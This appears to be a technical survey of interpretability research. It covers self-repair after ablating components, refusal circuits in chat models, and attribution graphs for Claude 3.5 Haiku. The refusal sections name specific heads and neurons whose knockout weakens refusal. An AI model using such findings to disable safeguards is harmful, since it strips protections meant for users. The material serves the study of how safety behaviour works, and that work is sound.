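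Removing a component can have little effect either because another component takes over or because a later component that was cancelling its output now cancels less. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model in which one component writes $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the first, and the output is zero whether or not $x$ is present. If $f$ is zero when $x$ has its normal value and $u$ when $x$ is missing, the output is always $u$. Removing $x$ doesn't change the output in either case, but the later component takes over only in the second.

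In Chinchilla 7B, changes in attention layers mattered more after early ablations, and changes in MLP layers mattered more after later ones. The tightest relationship in the paper was at layer 23, where nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers that erased less, so hardly anything took over.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead, without testing it, that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work when one fails.

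### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole attention layer is a lot to remove, and factual prompts are a small part of what a model reads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families on text from the Pile, a large training dataset. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

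where both changes concern the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit directly, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, even on the 2% of tokens where they had the largest direct effects. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's entire direct effect on another. When it exceeded that effect, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between those effects and the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but identified two contributors.

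One is the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the number by which it divides the residual stream in the intact model, and $S'$ the number after the ablation. If no other component changes its output,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

A head that promotes the right token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every other contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, $S/S'$, is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

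For a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, resample ablation reduced the normalisation scale on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, mean ablation on 99%, and zero ablation on all of them. Across many layers and models, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. This offset requires no special mechanism and would occur even if no component responded to the ablation.

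The other contributor is a small number of *anti-erasure neurons*. These neurons normally counteract part of a head's output, and they counteract it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out.

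Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by reducing the remaining error. If the first head that could supply "Mary" is missing, the stream still lacks the name, and a later head can supply it. As evidence for this, the backup name movers move names on ordinary text, and they start doing so in the IOI task when given the stream that the main name movers read. Other components don't seem to compensate when previous-token and induction heads are removed, which counts against the hypothesis, though Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

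### Searching for backups

Testing components one at a time in the intact model will not find a backup that does nothing until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model.

Their method measures the effect of ablating each head both with the name movers present and with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 Small, it ranked a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 94% fell to about 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, with similar damage to the model, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

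They also removed the name movers and held the heads they had found at their normal outputs. The logit difference then fell sharply, which is good evidence that changes in those heads account for much of the repair.

The eight backup heads may not all be dormant. Attention heads in the same layer read the same stream and cannot read each other's output. Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the third name mover, 10.0, is in a later layer. Removing the name movers therefore can't activate 9.0 and 9.7 or otherwise change their output. The effect of ablating these two heads can still grow, because later components and the final normalisation treat their output differently.

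### The dose of an ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) questions more generally whether later components switch on when a signal is removed. An ablation gives two readings of a later component, one with the signal and one without. From two readings, researchers cannot tell whether the component switches on when the signal disappears or always responds in proportion to it. They can tell these apart by varying the signal in steps.

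They gave each model a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Every statement had a partner of the opposite kind that differed only in the fact asserted. Let $a$ be the activation of some important neuron on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, setting the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

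applies a *dose* of $\lambda$. A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between true and false, and $-1$ gives it the value from the partner statement.

Any other replacement value $v$ also corresponds to a dose, $\lambda(v) = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, so zero ablation is a dose of $-2$. An experimenter who sets this neuron to zero to remove its signal instead reverses the signal and doubles it.

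To measure how a later unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the important neuron, which they call the core, to a chosen dose.
2. In this altered network, they replace the later unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core has received the mirror-image dose.
3. They record how far this second change lowers the *verdict margin*, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

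The drop in step 3 is the later unit's contribution at that dose. The contribution is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. The direct damage from step 1 cancels out because it is present both before and after the second change.

The proposed law is that a unit $r$ contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and the fixed number $\gamma_r$ is its *gain*. A unit with negative gain is a *counterweight*, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with positive gain is a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

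Take a counterweight with own = 1 and gain = −2, and compare it with an imaginary component that really does switch:

| Dose to the core | Counterweight | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −1 | −1 |
| +½ | 0 | −1 |
| 0 (signal removed) | +1 | +1 |
| −½ | +2 | +1 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | +3 | +1 |

The two give identical readings at doses +1 and 0. An experimenter with only those readings would report in both cases that a component opposing the answer had become a backup, even though the counterweight's gain stayed at −2 throughout and only its input changed.

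### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In every model, reversing one or two core neurons removed slightly more than half of the verdict margin. The later units were mostly neurons, with some output directions of heads and MLP layers. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false", "wrong" and "illusion", and fixed the list before applying any doses.

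Of the 81 units downstream of a core, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. The paper describes these 68 as following the law, but the test only checks whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the relationship is linear. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

The researchers tested the shape separately by fitting each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then taking new measurements at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, and the typical error was about 9% of a unit's whole range. However, the new doses lie between the ones used for fitting, and a slightly curved line through the same three points had about one sixth of the squared error. The response is therefore close to linear, with a small but measurable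 bend. It is also an average over roughly 500 prompt pairs per model, so many small switches with different thresholds could produce a similar result.

Beyond a dose of −1, where the core takes values that neither statement in the pair produces, the response levels off and the law fails. One Gemma neuron opposed the right answer in the intact model but supported it at −1, restoring 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. The strongest counterweight in Qwen still opposed the answer at −1 and began to support it only at larger doses, where the law no longer holds.

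If gains are fixed, they should depend on the weights. Without running the model, the researchers compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each unit reads. Units with closer alignment tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Alignment doesn't predict the gain's exact size or its sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlated about as strongly with the unit's contribution in the intact model, and the researchers do not claim that it isolates the gain.

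### Doses in the name-picking circuit

The researchers had chosen the task and the units themselves, so they repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 served as the core, and the partner sentences swapped the two names. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they can respond to these two heads.

Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the largest gain, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. The seven also included four of the six backup name movers in those layers, while the other two barely responded. The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it reads the core's signal largely through 10.7. When the researchers fixed 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became a straight line.

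None of the heads in layer 8 or earlier, which the intervention cannot reach, had a reliable gain. This check is somewhat fragile, because without the readings from the intact model, one unreachable head appeared to have a gain and two reachable heads no longer appeared to have one.

### One cause or several

Ahmad and colleagues present their law as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely to exist. The law explains much of the earlier evidence, since head 10.7 and anti-erasure neurons that offset a fixed share of a head's signal are both counterweights.

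The law may also explain some of the noise, because a steady component will look erratic to an experimenter who doesn't know the dose. In resample ablation, little changes if the replacement comes from a prompt of the same kind as the original, but the signal reverses if it comes from one of the opposite kind. Even mean ablation, which looks more controlled, gives a different dose on every pair. In the IOI experiment, the dose averaged close to zero, but 40% of the doses for head 9.6 were outside the natural range, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

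Normalisation is harder to fit into this account. In the true-or-false task, it explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units that the researchers checked. But their intervention replaced one natural activation with another, or overshot it, and neither shrinks the residual stream as deletion does. They acknowledge that this check does not apply to deletion, where Rushing and Nanda found the normalisation effect. An ordinary ablation therefore has at least two sources of self-repair, even if every component follows the dose law.

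In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the correct name in the IOI task, then measured how much of the 0.97 logits of repair came from each of several sources. Weaker suppression by copy-suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 logits, changes in the remaining heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and the final normalisation for about 0.14.

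The balance also depended on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct support from each. The 410-million-parameter model recovered slightly more than the full amount, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the small model normally applies about 1.1 logits of copy suppression, which can relax after an ablation, whereas the large one applies 0.2. The large model's other heads also compensated for much less.

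This does not refute the dose law, because the 0.51 logits from other components could also come from counterweights. The accounting shows where repair comes from but not how it varies with the signal. Similarly, a straight line describes how a unit responds, but we can't infer from it how much of the total repair the unit supplies.

Even the dispute over dormant backups is partly about terminology. A unit with own = 2 and gain = −2 contributes 0 in the intact network, 2 when the signal is removed and 4 when it is reversed. Gong and colleagues would call this unit a dormant backup, and Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. One Mistral neuron is close to this case, with own = 0.095 and gain = −0.093. It normally contributes almost nothing to the verdict but supports it when the core fails. "Counterweight" is a misleading name for this neuron because it normally exerts no opposition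 that a failure of the core could release. "Dormant" is also misleading if it implies that the neuron responds only when the core fails, because it also responds to small changes in the core.

The two accounts would conflict if a component ignored ordinary variation in a signal and acted only when the signal disappeared. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule this out. They studied one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and ten heads in GPT-2 Small. In both settings, every prompt has a natural partner. Most of the text that Rushing and Nanda used has no obvious partner, so it isn't clear how to define a dose there, and the noisiest evidence remains untested. For now, the dose law describes many individual components well, but the case that self-repair as a whole has several causes is stronger.

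### Reading importance off an ablation

A small total effect can mean that a component does little, that it does a lot but later components normally cancel much of it, or that other components would take over its function if it were removed. Measuring the direct effect as well helps distinguish the first possibility from the other two. Distinguishing the second from the third requires looking at what the later components were writing before the ablation.

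Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about what this means for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Losing even a large fraction of their measured effect seldom hides them. The risk is greater for borderline components and for narrow tasks such as IOI, where repair can be almost complete. They recommend holding the normalisation scale fixed, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation. Ablating several components together, as in Gong and colleagues' method, can reveal components that single ablations miss.

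Under the dose account, a component's measured importance depends on how far the experimenter pushed its signal, so researchers need to report the dose along with the measurement. Otherwise, two experiments described as "ablating" a head may have changed its signal by quite different amounts. Where prompts come in natural pairs, researchers can choose several doses within the signal's normal range and report the slope of the effect against dose.

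Comparisons between models need similar care. Gupta and colleagues also reduced the numerical precision of the heads that retrieve the name, which developers do to make models cheaper to run. In Pythia-410M, a deliberately crude version of this reduced the direct support from ten heads by 1.70 logits, but reduced the output by only 0.54. A developer who looked only at the output would conclude that the compression was fairly harmless, and might apply it to a larger model that repairs much less.

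## A trigger head and amplifying heads in refusals

Direct logit attribution, like ablation, can make a component look less important than it is. For instance, it would undervalue the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which mainly redirect other heads. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, argues that refusals in chat models also start with a head that acts through other heads. In this account, the middle layers form a representation of the sensitive content in a prompt. An attention head slightly later, the gate, reads this representation and writes its own signal. Heads in later layers, the amplifiers, respond to that signal by pushing the output towards a refusal.

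### Matched prompts

Frank tested the model on two kinds of prompt, harmful requests and questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China. Each set has 120 pairs, each made up of a sensitive prompt and a control with the same structure. In one pair, the sensitive prompt is about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the control is about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

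The main case study is Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Linear probes pick out the political prompts with perfect accuracy, but probes trained on random labels are just as accurate, so this proves little. Frank therefore left one category of topics at a time out of the probes' training data. The real probes were still right on 91% to 100% of prompts in the missing category, while the random-label probes dropped to chance.

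The signal forms around layers 15 and 16. Its strength depends on both the sensitive word in a prompt and how the prompt uses it. Something other than the signal's strength must also affect the response, because in a small exploratory set, one prompt with a probe score of 8.19 received a factual answer while another with a score of 7.76 received a refusal.

### Four measurements

Frank's four methods answer different questions, and a head can rank high on one and low on another.

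*Direct logit attribution* compares what a head adds to the logits of typical refusal words with what it adds to the first meaningful word of the control answer. Frank calculates this on both prompts in a pair, and the difference shows which heads push the output towards a refusal.

*Directional intervention* changes a head's output along the direction associated with sensitive content, then measures how much more likely the control answer becomes after the sensitive prompt. This tests whether that part of the output has any effect. The intervention reverses and enlarges the signal, so it is a bigger change than deleting it. In the previous section's terms, it is a large dose, which may be good enough for ranking heads but not for estimating what they normally contribute.

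*Activation interchange* is activation patching of a single head, done in both directions between the two prompts. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average loss per token of the control answer when it follows prompt $p$. This loss is normally higher after the sensitive prompt $s$ than after the control prompt $c$. For head $h$,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)},$$

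where $h \leftarrow c$ means that the head's activations come from the control run. Frank averages the top and bottom of each fraction over all pairs before dividing. Necessity is the share of the gap that closes when the head behaves as it does on the control prompt. Sufficiency is the share that opens when the head alone behaves as it does on the sensitive prompt.

*Gate knockout* sets the gate's output to zero and repeats the attribution for selected later heads. If a later head now pushes less towards a refusal, its contribution depended on the gate. The other three methods can't establish this, because a head that writes straight to the logits could score well on both necessity and sufficiency without triggering any later heads.

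### The gate in Qwen3-8B

The gate is head 17.17, which would be easy to miss. It ranks 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by output attribution over 120 pairs. Frank tried four related definitions of the refusal score, and the head's rank stayed between 277th and 314th. It ranked sixth by directional intervention on an earlier set of 24 pairs, where head 22.7 ranked first.

Head 17.17 ranked first in the interchange test, with the strongest combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%) of the ten heads tested. Frank checked this against chance by randomly flipping the signs of each pair's results 10,000 times. None of the ten heads matched head 17.17's real score in any of the resulting datasets.

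The attention patterns fit the proposed roles. The gate attends mainly to the relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on control prompts. The amplifiers, in layers 22 and 23, attend to formatting and position tokens, so they don't seem to process the content again.

When Frank knocked out the gate, five of six later heads pushed 5% to 26% less towards a refusal. Head 22.7 pushed about 17% less. The sixth, head 22.6, pushed about 10% more, which may be a small case of self-repair.

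Some of this weakening is not specific to the gate. In a check on 20 pairs, knocking out the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, while knocking out one of ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The smallest of the five drops could therefore result from removing almost any head. For two of the five, the 95% confidence interval barely excludes zero, and Frank did not adjust the intervals for testing several heads.

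### Why output attribution can miss a trigger

Suppose a gate writes a vector at right angles to the refusal direction, and each of five later heads adds 0.3 to the refusal score when it reads that vector. Attribution assigns 0 to the gate and a total of 1.5 to the later heads. But if the gate doesn't write its vector, the whole 1.5 disappears. A researcher who intervened only on the heads with the highest attribution would never test the gate.

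Head 17.17 looks like a weaker version of this. Frank also measured how much each head writes along the direction that distinguishes sensitive prompts from controls, and head 17.17 ranked second among all heads up to its own layer. It therefore writes strongly in a direction that later heads could read, but that direction has little to do with the logits of refusal words.

On sensitive prompts, the gate's own contribution to the refusal score is slightly negative, at −0.041, compared with +0.168 for head 22.7. "Amplifier" is a loose name for head 22.7, because the gate's output contains no push towards refusal to amplify. It would be more accurate to say that head 22.7 partly converts the gate's signal into such a push.

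### Two more gates and nine candidates

Frank applied all four methods to two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Later heads that weakened | Later heads that strengthened | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.7 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.2 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 |

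The order of events is the same in all three, but the details differ. In Phi-4-mini, the gate directly adds 0.74 to the refusal score, about half as much as the strongest amplifier, head 16.13. Attribution would probably have found this gate, so a trigger isn't always hidden from attribution. Head 16.13 strengthened slightly when Frank removed the gate, which suggests that it gets much of its signal from somewhere other than the gate.

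Two of the heads that Frank chose for comparison in the Gemma experiment serve as an accidental control, because they are in layers before the gate and its output cannot reach them. Their measured contributions still changed, probably because the knockout altered the final normalisation. The larger change was 0.0010, compared with 0.0049 and 0.0097 for the two later heads that weakened. An earlier version of the preprint counted one of the unreachable heads as a weakened amplifier, but the latest version excludes both.

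The evidence from nine further models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, is much weaker. Frank ran the first three methods on them but not the knockout. The best candidate in each had a necessity between 1.0% and 4.7%. But a model would have a top candidate even if it had no trigger head, and the selection rule did not require both necessity and sufficiency to be positive. In Llama-3.3-70B, the chosen head had slightly negative sufficiency, so Frank does not count it as a trigger. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best candidate was in layer 13 with 16 prompt pairs but in layer 27 with 120.

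Another problem is that the candidates in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B can't be gates in Frank's sense, because they are all in the last layer and have no later heads to trigger. The screens show that single heads with a measurable effect are common, but they don't show that the gate-and-amplifier arrangement is.

### How much weight the model can bear

The preprint has a single author and reports small effects. If the average gap between the two prompts were 2 nats, swapping the activations of head 17.17 would close it by about 0.023 nats, a small total effect for a gate. The head stands out only compared with nine others. Self-repair could be hiding part of the effect, as it did for the name movers, but the published tests don't show how much.

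Those nine heads are less than 1% of the model. Frank chose the ten heads for interchange because they ranked highest by directional intervention, so a trigger that ranked lower would not have been tested. A stronger gate may exist elsewhere in Qwen3-8B.

The measure of necessity also has a problem, because it depends on the likelihood of the control answer. An answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square, whether or not the model is about to refuse. The gap therefore reflects a change of topic as well as a change of policy, and a head that only carries the topic could score on both necessity and sufficiency. This affects the knockout less because it tracks the logits of refusal words.

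For most of the 120 political prompts, the signal that Frank measured in Qwen3-8B did not end in a refusal. According to automated labels, the model refused only 9 of them outright, 8 of which were about Tiananmen Square. It gave factual, slanted or evasive answers to most of the others.

The largest gap in the account is the role of MLP blocks. They supply about 23% of the direct signal on the full set of political prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. On another internal measure, swapping the most important MLP layers had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. This comparison is uneven because a whole MLP layer is much larger than one head. Frank has not identified which features in those layers matter. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses the term "MLP-dominant" for refusal circuits in which the causally important components are MLP blocks instead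 of heads. In such a model, the gate and amplifiers might be a minor part of the mechanism.

Finally, most of these results concern logits and probabilities inside the model, not the text it writes. When Frank looked at generated text, he found that control of the final response was spread over many heads. He also compared an internal measure of the refusal signal with human labels for 96 responses. The overall correlation was 0.43, but after he removed the differences between experimental conditions it was −0.09, with a wide interval around zero. The measure did not reliably predict which individual prompts a model would refuse.

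### Independent evidence for detection before refusal

The general idea that a model first represents harm and then decides on a response has better support than any particular gate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models at two token positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the end of the fixed formatting between that instruction and the model's reply.

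They looked at cases where harmfulness and refusal did not match, such as harmful requests that a model accepts. At the end of the instruction, these requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the end of the formatting, they resembled other accepted requests. Harmless requests that a model refuses resembled other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and other refused requests at the end of the formatting. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction.

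This fits Frank's account, because some attention heads must then carry information from the first position to the second. Zhao and colleagues do not identify these heads.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, come closest to doing so. They used pairs of prompts that differ by one word, which makes one of them harmful. Their "detection heads" attend to this word, much as Frank's gate does, and their "refusal heads" write in a direction associated with refusals while the model generates its reply. They swapped the outputs of the detection heads, as a group, between the two prompts and measured how the refusal heads responded.

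In five of six models, giving the detection heads the outputs they produce on harmless prompts closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. The reverse swap closed 39.4% to 70.6%. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%, so the link is weak there or the signal mostly takes another route. These results are good evidence that early heads influence later ones in the way Frank proposes, but the percentages can't be compared with Frank's 1.13%, because Chu and colleagues swapped several heads at once and measured later heads instead of the likelihood of an answer.

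The same study adds to the doubt about MLP blocks. Removing a set of neurons aligned with refusal weakened the refusal heads even more than removing the detection heads did. These neurons must get their information about the harmful word from attention heads, but they may be an essential middle step that a causal model leaves out if it includes only heads.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each of a selected set of attention and MLP blocks contributes to the refusal direction in four models. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions, while those of MLP blocks were smaller and more spread out. In Qwen3-4B, two MLP blocks wrote against refusal. This seems to be the reverse of the previous finding, but this form of attribution measures how much each block writes to the signal,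 so it could miss a block that controls the signal, just as Frank's attribution missed head 17.17.

Some heads also oppose others. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that, in reasoning models, the contributions of a small fraction of heads are strongly negatively correlated with refusal. This correlation alone is not enough to classify those heads as regulators.

Which heads count as important depends on the test. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined all 1,024 heads of a Llama 2 chat model one at a time and found that only a minority mattered for safety. They also compared two ways of disabling a head, one acting on its attention and the other on its output, and found little overlap between the ten heads each method ranked as most important.

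Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the lists of heads for two chat models built on the same base model, which suggests that pretraining shapes these heads. Across three generations of Qwen models, however, Frank found at most two of the top 20 heads in common between generations, so researchers would have to search for the gate again in each new generation.

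## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it recognises a name

Frank's account of refusals relies on attention heads and leaves the MLP blocks mostly unexplained. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that instead breaks MLP blocks into parts that people can interpret, but takes attention patterns as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

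Lindsey and colleagues also studied a different kind of refusal. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the model apologises and says that it cannot find a definitive record of him. The researchers traced the difference to one group of features that inhibits another.

### Replacing neurons with features

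A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, so a causal model made of neurons is hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the language model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the language model's activations in terms of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

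Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, which has its own set of features at every layer. A feature reads the residual stream at its layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. It can then write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

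$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU applies the threshold. Training makes $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ as close as possible to the real MLP output, with a penalty for using many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

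Replacing every MLP block with its reconstruction produces a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention heads. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest tokens, using only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's transcoder is less accurate, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

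To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a *local* replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values in the original model, and add back the part of each MLP output that the features failed to reproduce. These additions appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence later nodes but have no inputs or interpretation. The local model is constructed to match the original's output exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

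### One edge, with numbers

An *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement model produces a particular next token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Because attention and normalisation are constants here, the route from one feature to the next is linear, and the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is therefore an activation multiplied by a weight:

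$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, e_t.$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector that $t$ uses to read the residual stream. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries $d_{s,\ell}$ through residual connections and the heads' OV matrices to the layer and position of $t$.

Suppose that the residual stream has just two dimensions. A known-entity feature on the token "Jordan" has activation 4, and writes the vector $(1, 2)$ at one layer for each unit of activation. One attention head copies this vector to the last token with an attention weight of 0.5, and the normalisation divides it by 2. A "can't answer" feature at the last token reads with the vector $(1, -2)$. Then

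$$w_{s \to t} = 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-2)\right) = -0.75, \qquad A_{s \to t} = 4 \times (-0.75) = -3.$$

A feature's input is the sum of the edges into it. Suppose the "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1, the known-entity feature contributes −3 to its input, and the rest of the graph contributes 2.5. The total is −0.5, so the "can't answer" feature stays off. Without the known-entity feature, the input would be 2.5 and the "can't answer" feature would be active.

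A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they add to one, and collect the results in a matrix $M$. The sum $M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots$ measures how strongly each node influences every other node over paths of every length. With the standard settings, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. Because the score ignores signs, two large contributions that cancel each other both count as influential.

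Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand into *supernodes*. The names in the following case, such as "can't answer" and "known entity", are labels for supernodes.

### Declining by default

In the graph for the Batkin question, sports-related features push the model towards naming a sport, but a stronger path through the "can't answer" features leads it to start an apology. The "can't answer" features get much of their input directly from features that are active on almost any chat-format prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they are on by default in a chat. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen the push towards an apology, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

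Outside the chat format, the same model completes the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Models learn to make plausible guesses when they train on ordinary text, and developers later train them to avoid guessing when they answer as an assistant.

In the Jordan graph, features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. On this account, the model declines by default unless features for something familiar switch the default off, so it doesn't need a component that detects unfamiliar names. The next section describes a similar default, in which models answer "no" when asked about concepts that researchers have injected into their activations.

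The known-entity features fit the earlier definition of a gate because they mainly determine whether the "can't answer" features act. They respond to the name but, as far as the graph shows, not to the strength of the push to decline, so there is little reason to call them regulators.

Attribution graphs are poorly suited to finding this kind of mechanism because by default they include only active features, and the mechanism depends on certain features being inactive in the Jordan prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing the two prompts and then looking for what had inhibited the features that were active for Batkin but weak or absent for Jordan. This works if a researcher already has a good contrast in mind, but searching without one would mean considering tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest concentrating on those that a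 single ablation would switch on.

### A familiar name and an unknown fact

The researchers then intervened on these features in the original model, using questions about sports and about academic papers. Andrej Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and Josh Batson is a less well-known one who worked on the study.

| Question | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate known-answer and known-entity features | Names an apparently random sport, in some cases chess |
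| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit known-answer features | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a famous paper that he did not write | Strongly inhibit known-answer features | Eventually declines |

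The last two rows suggest how a hallucination, meaning a confident false answer, can arise. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model could not name one of his papers. Once the model started to answer, it made a plausible guess, naming a well-known paper in Karpathy's field. The circuit seems to use a name's familiarity as a proxy for whether the model knows the fact in question.

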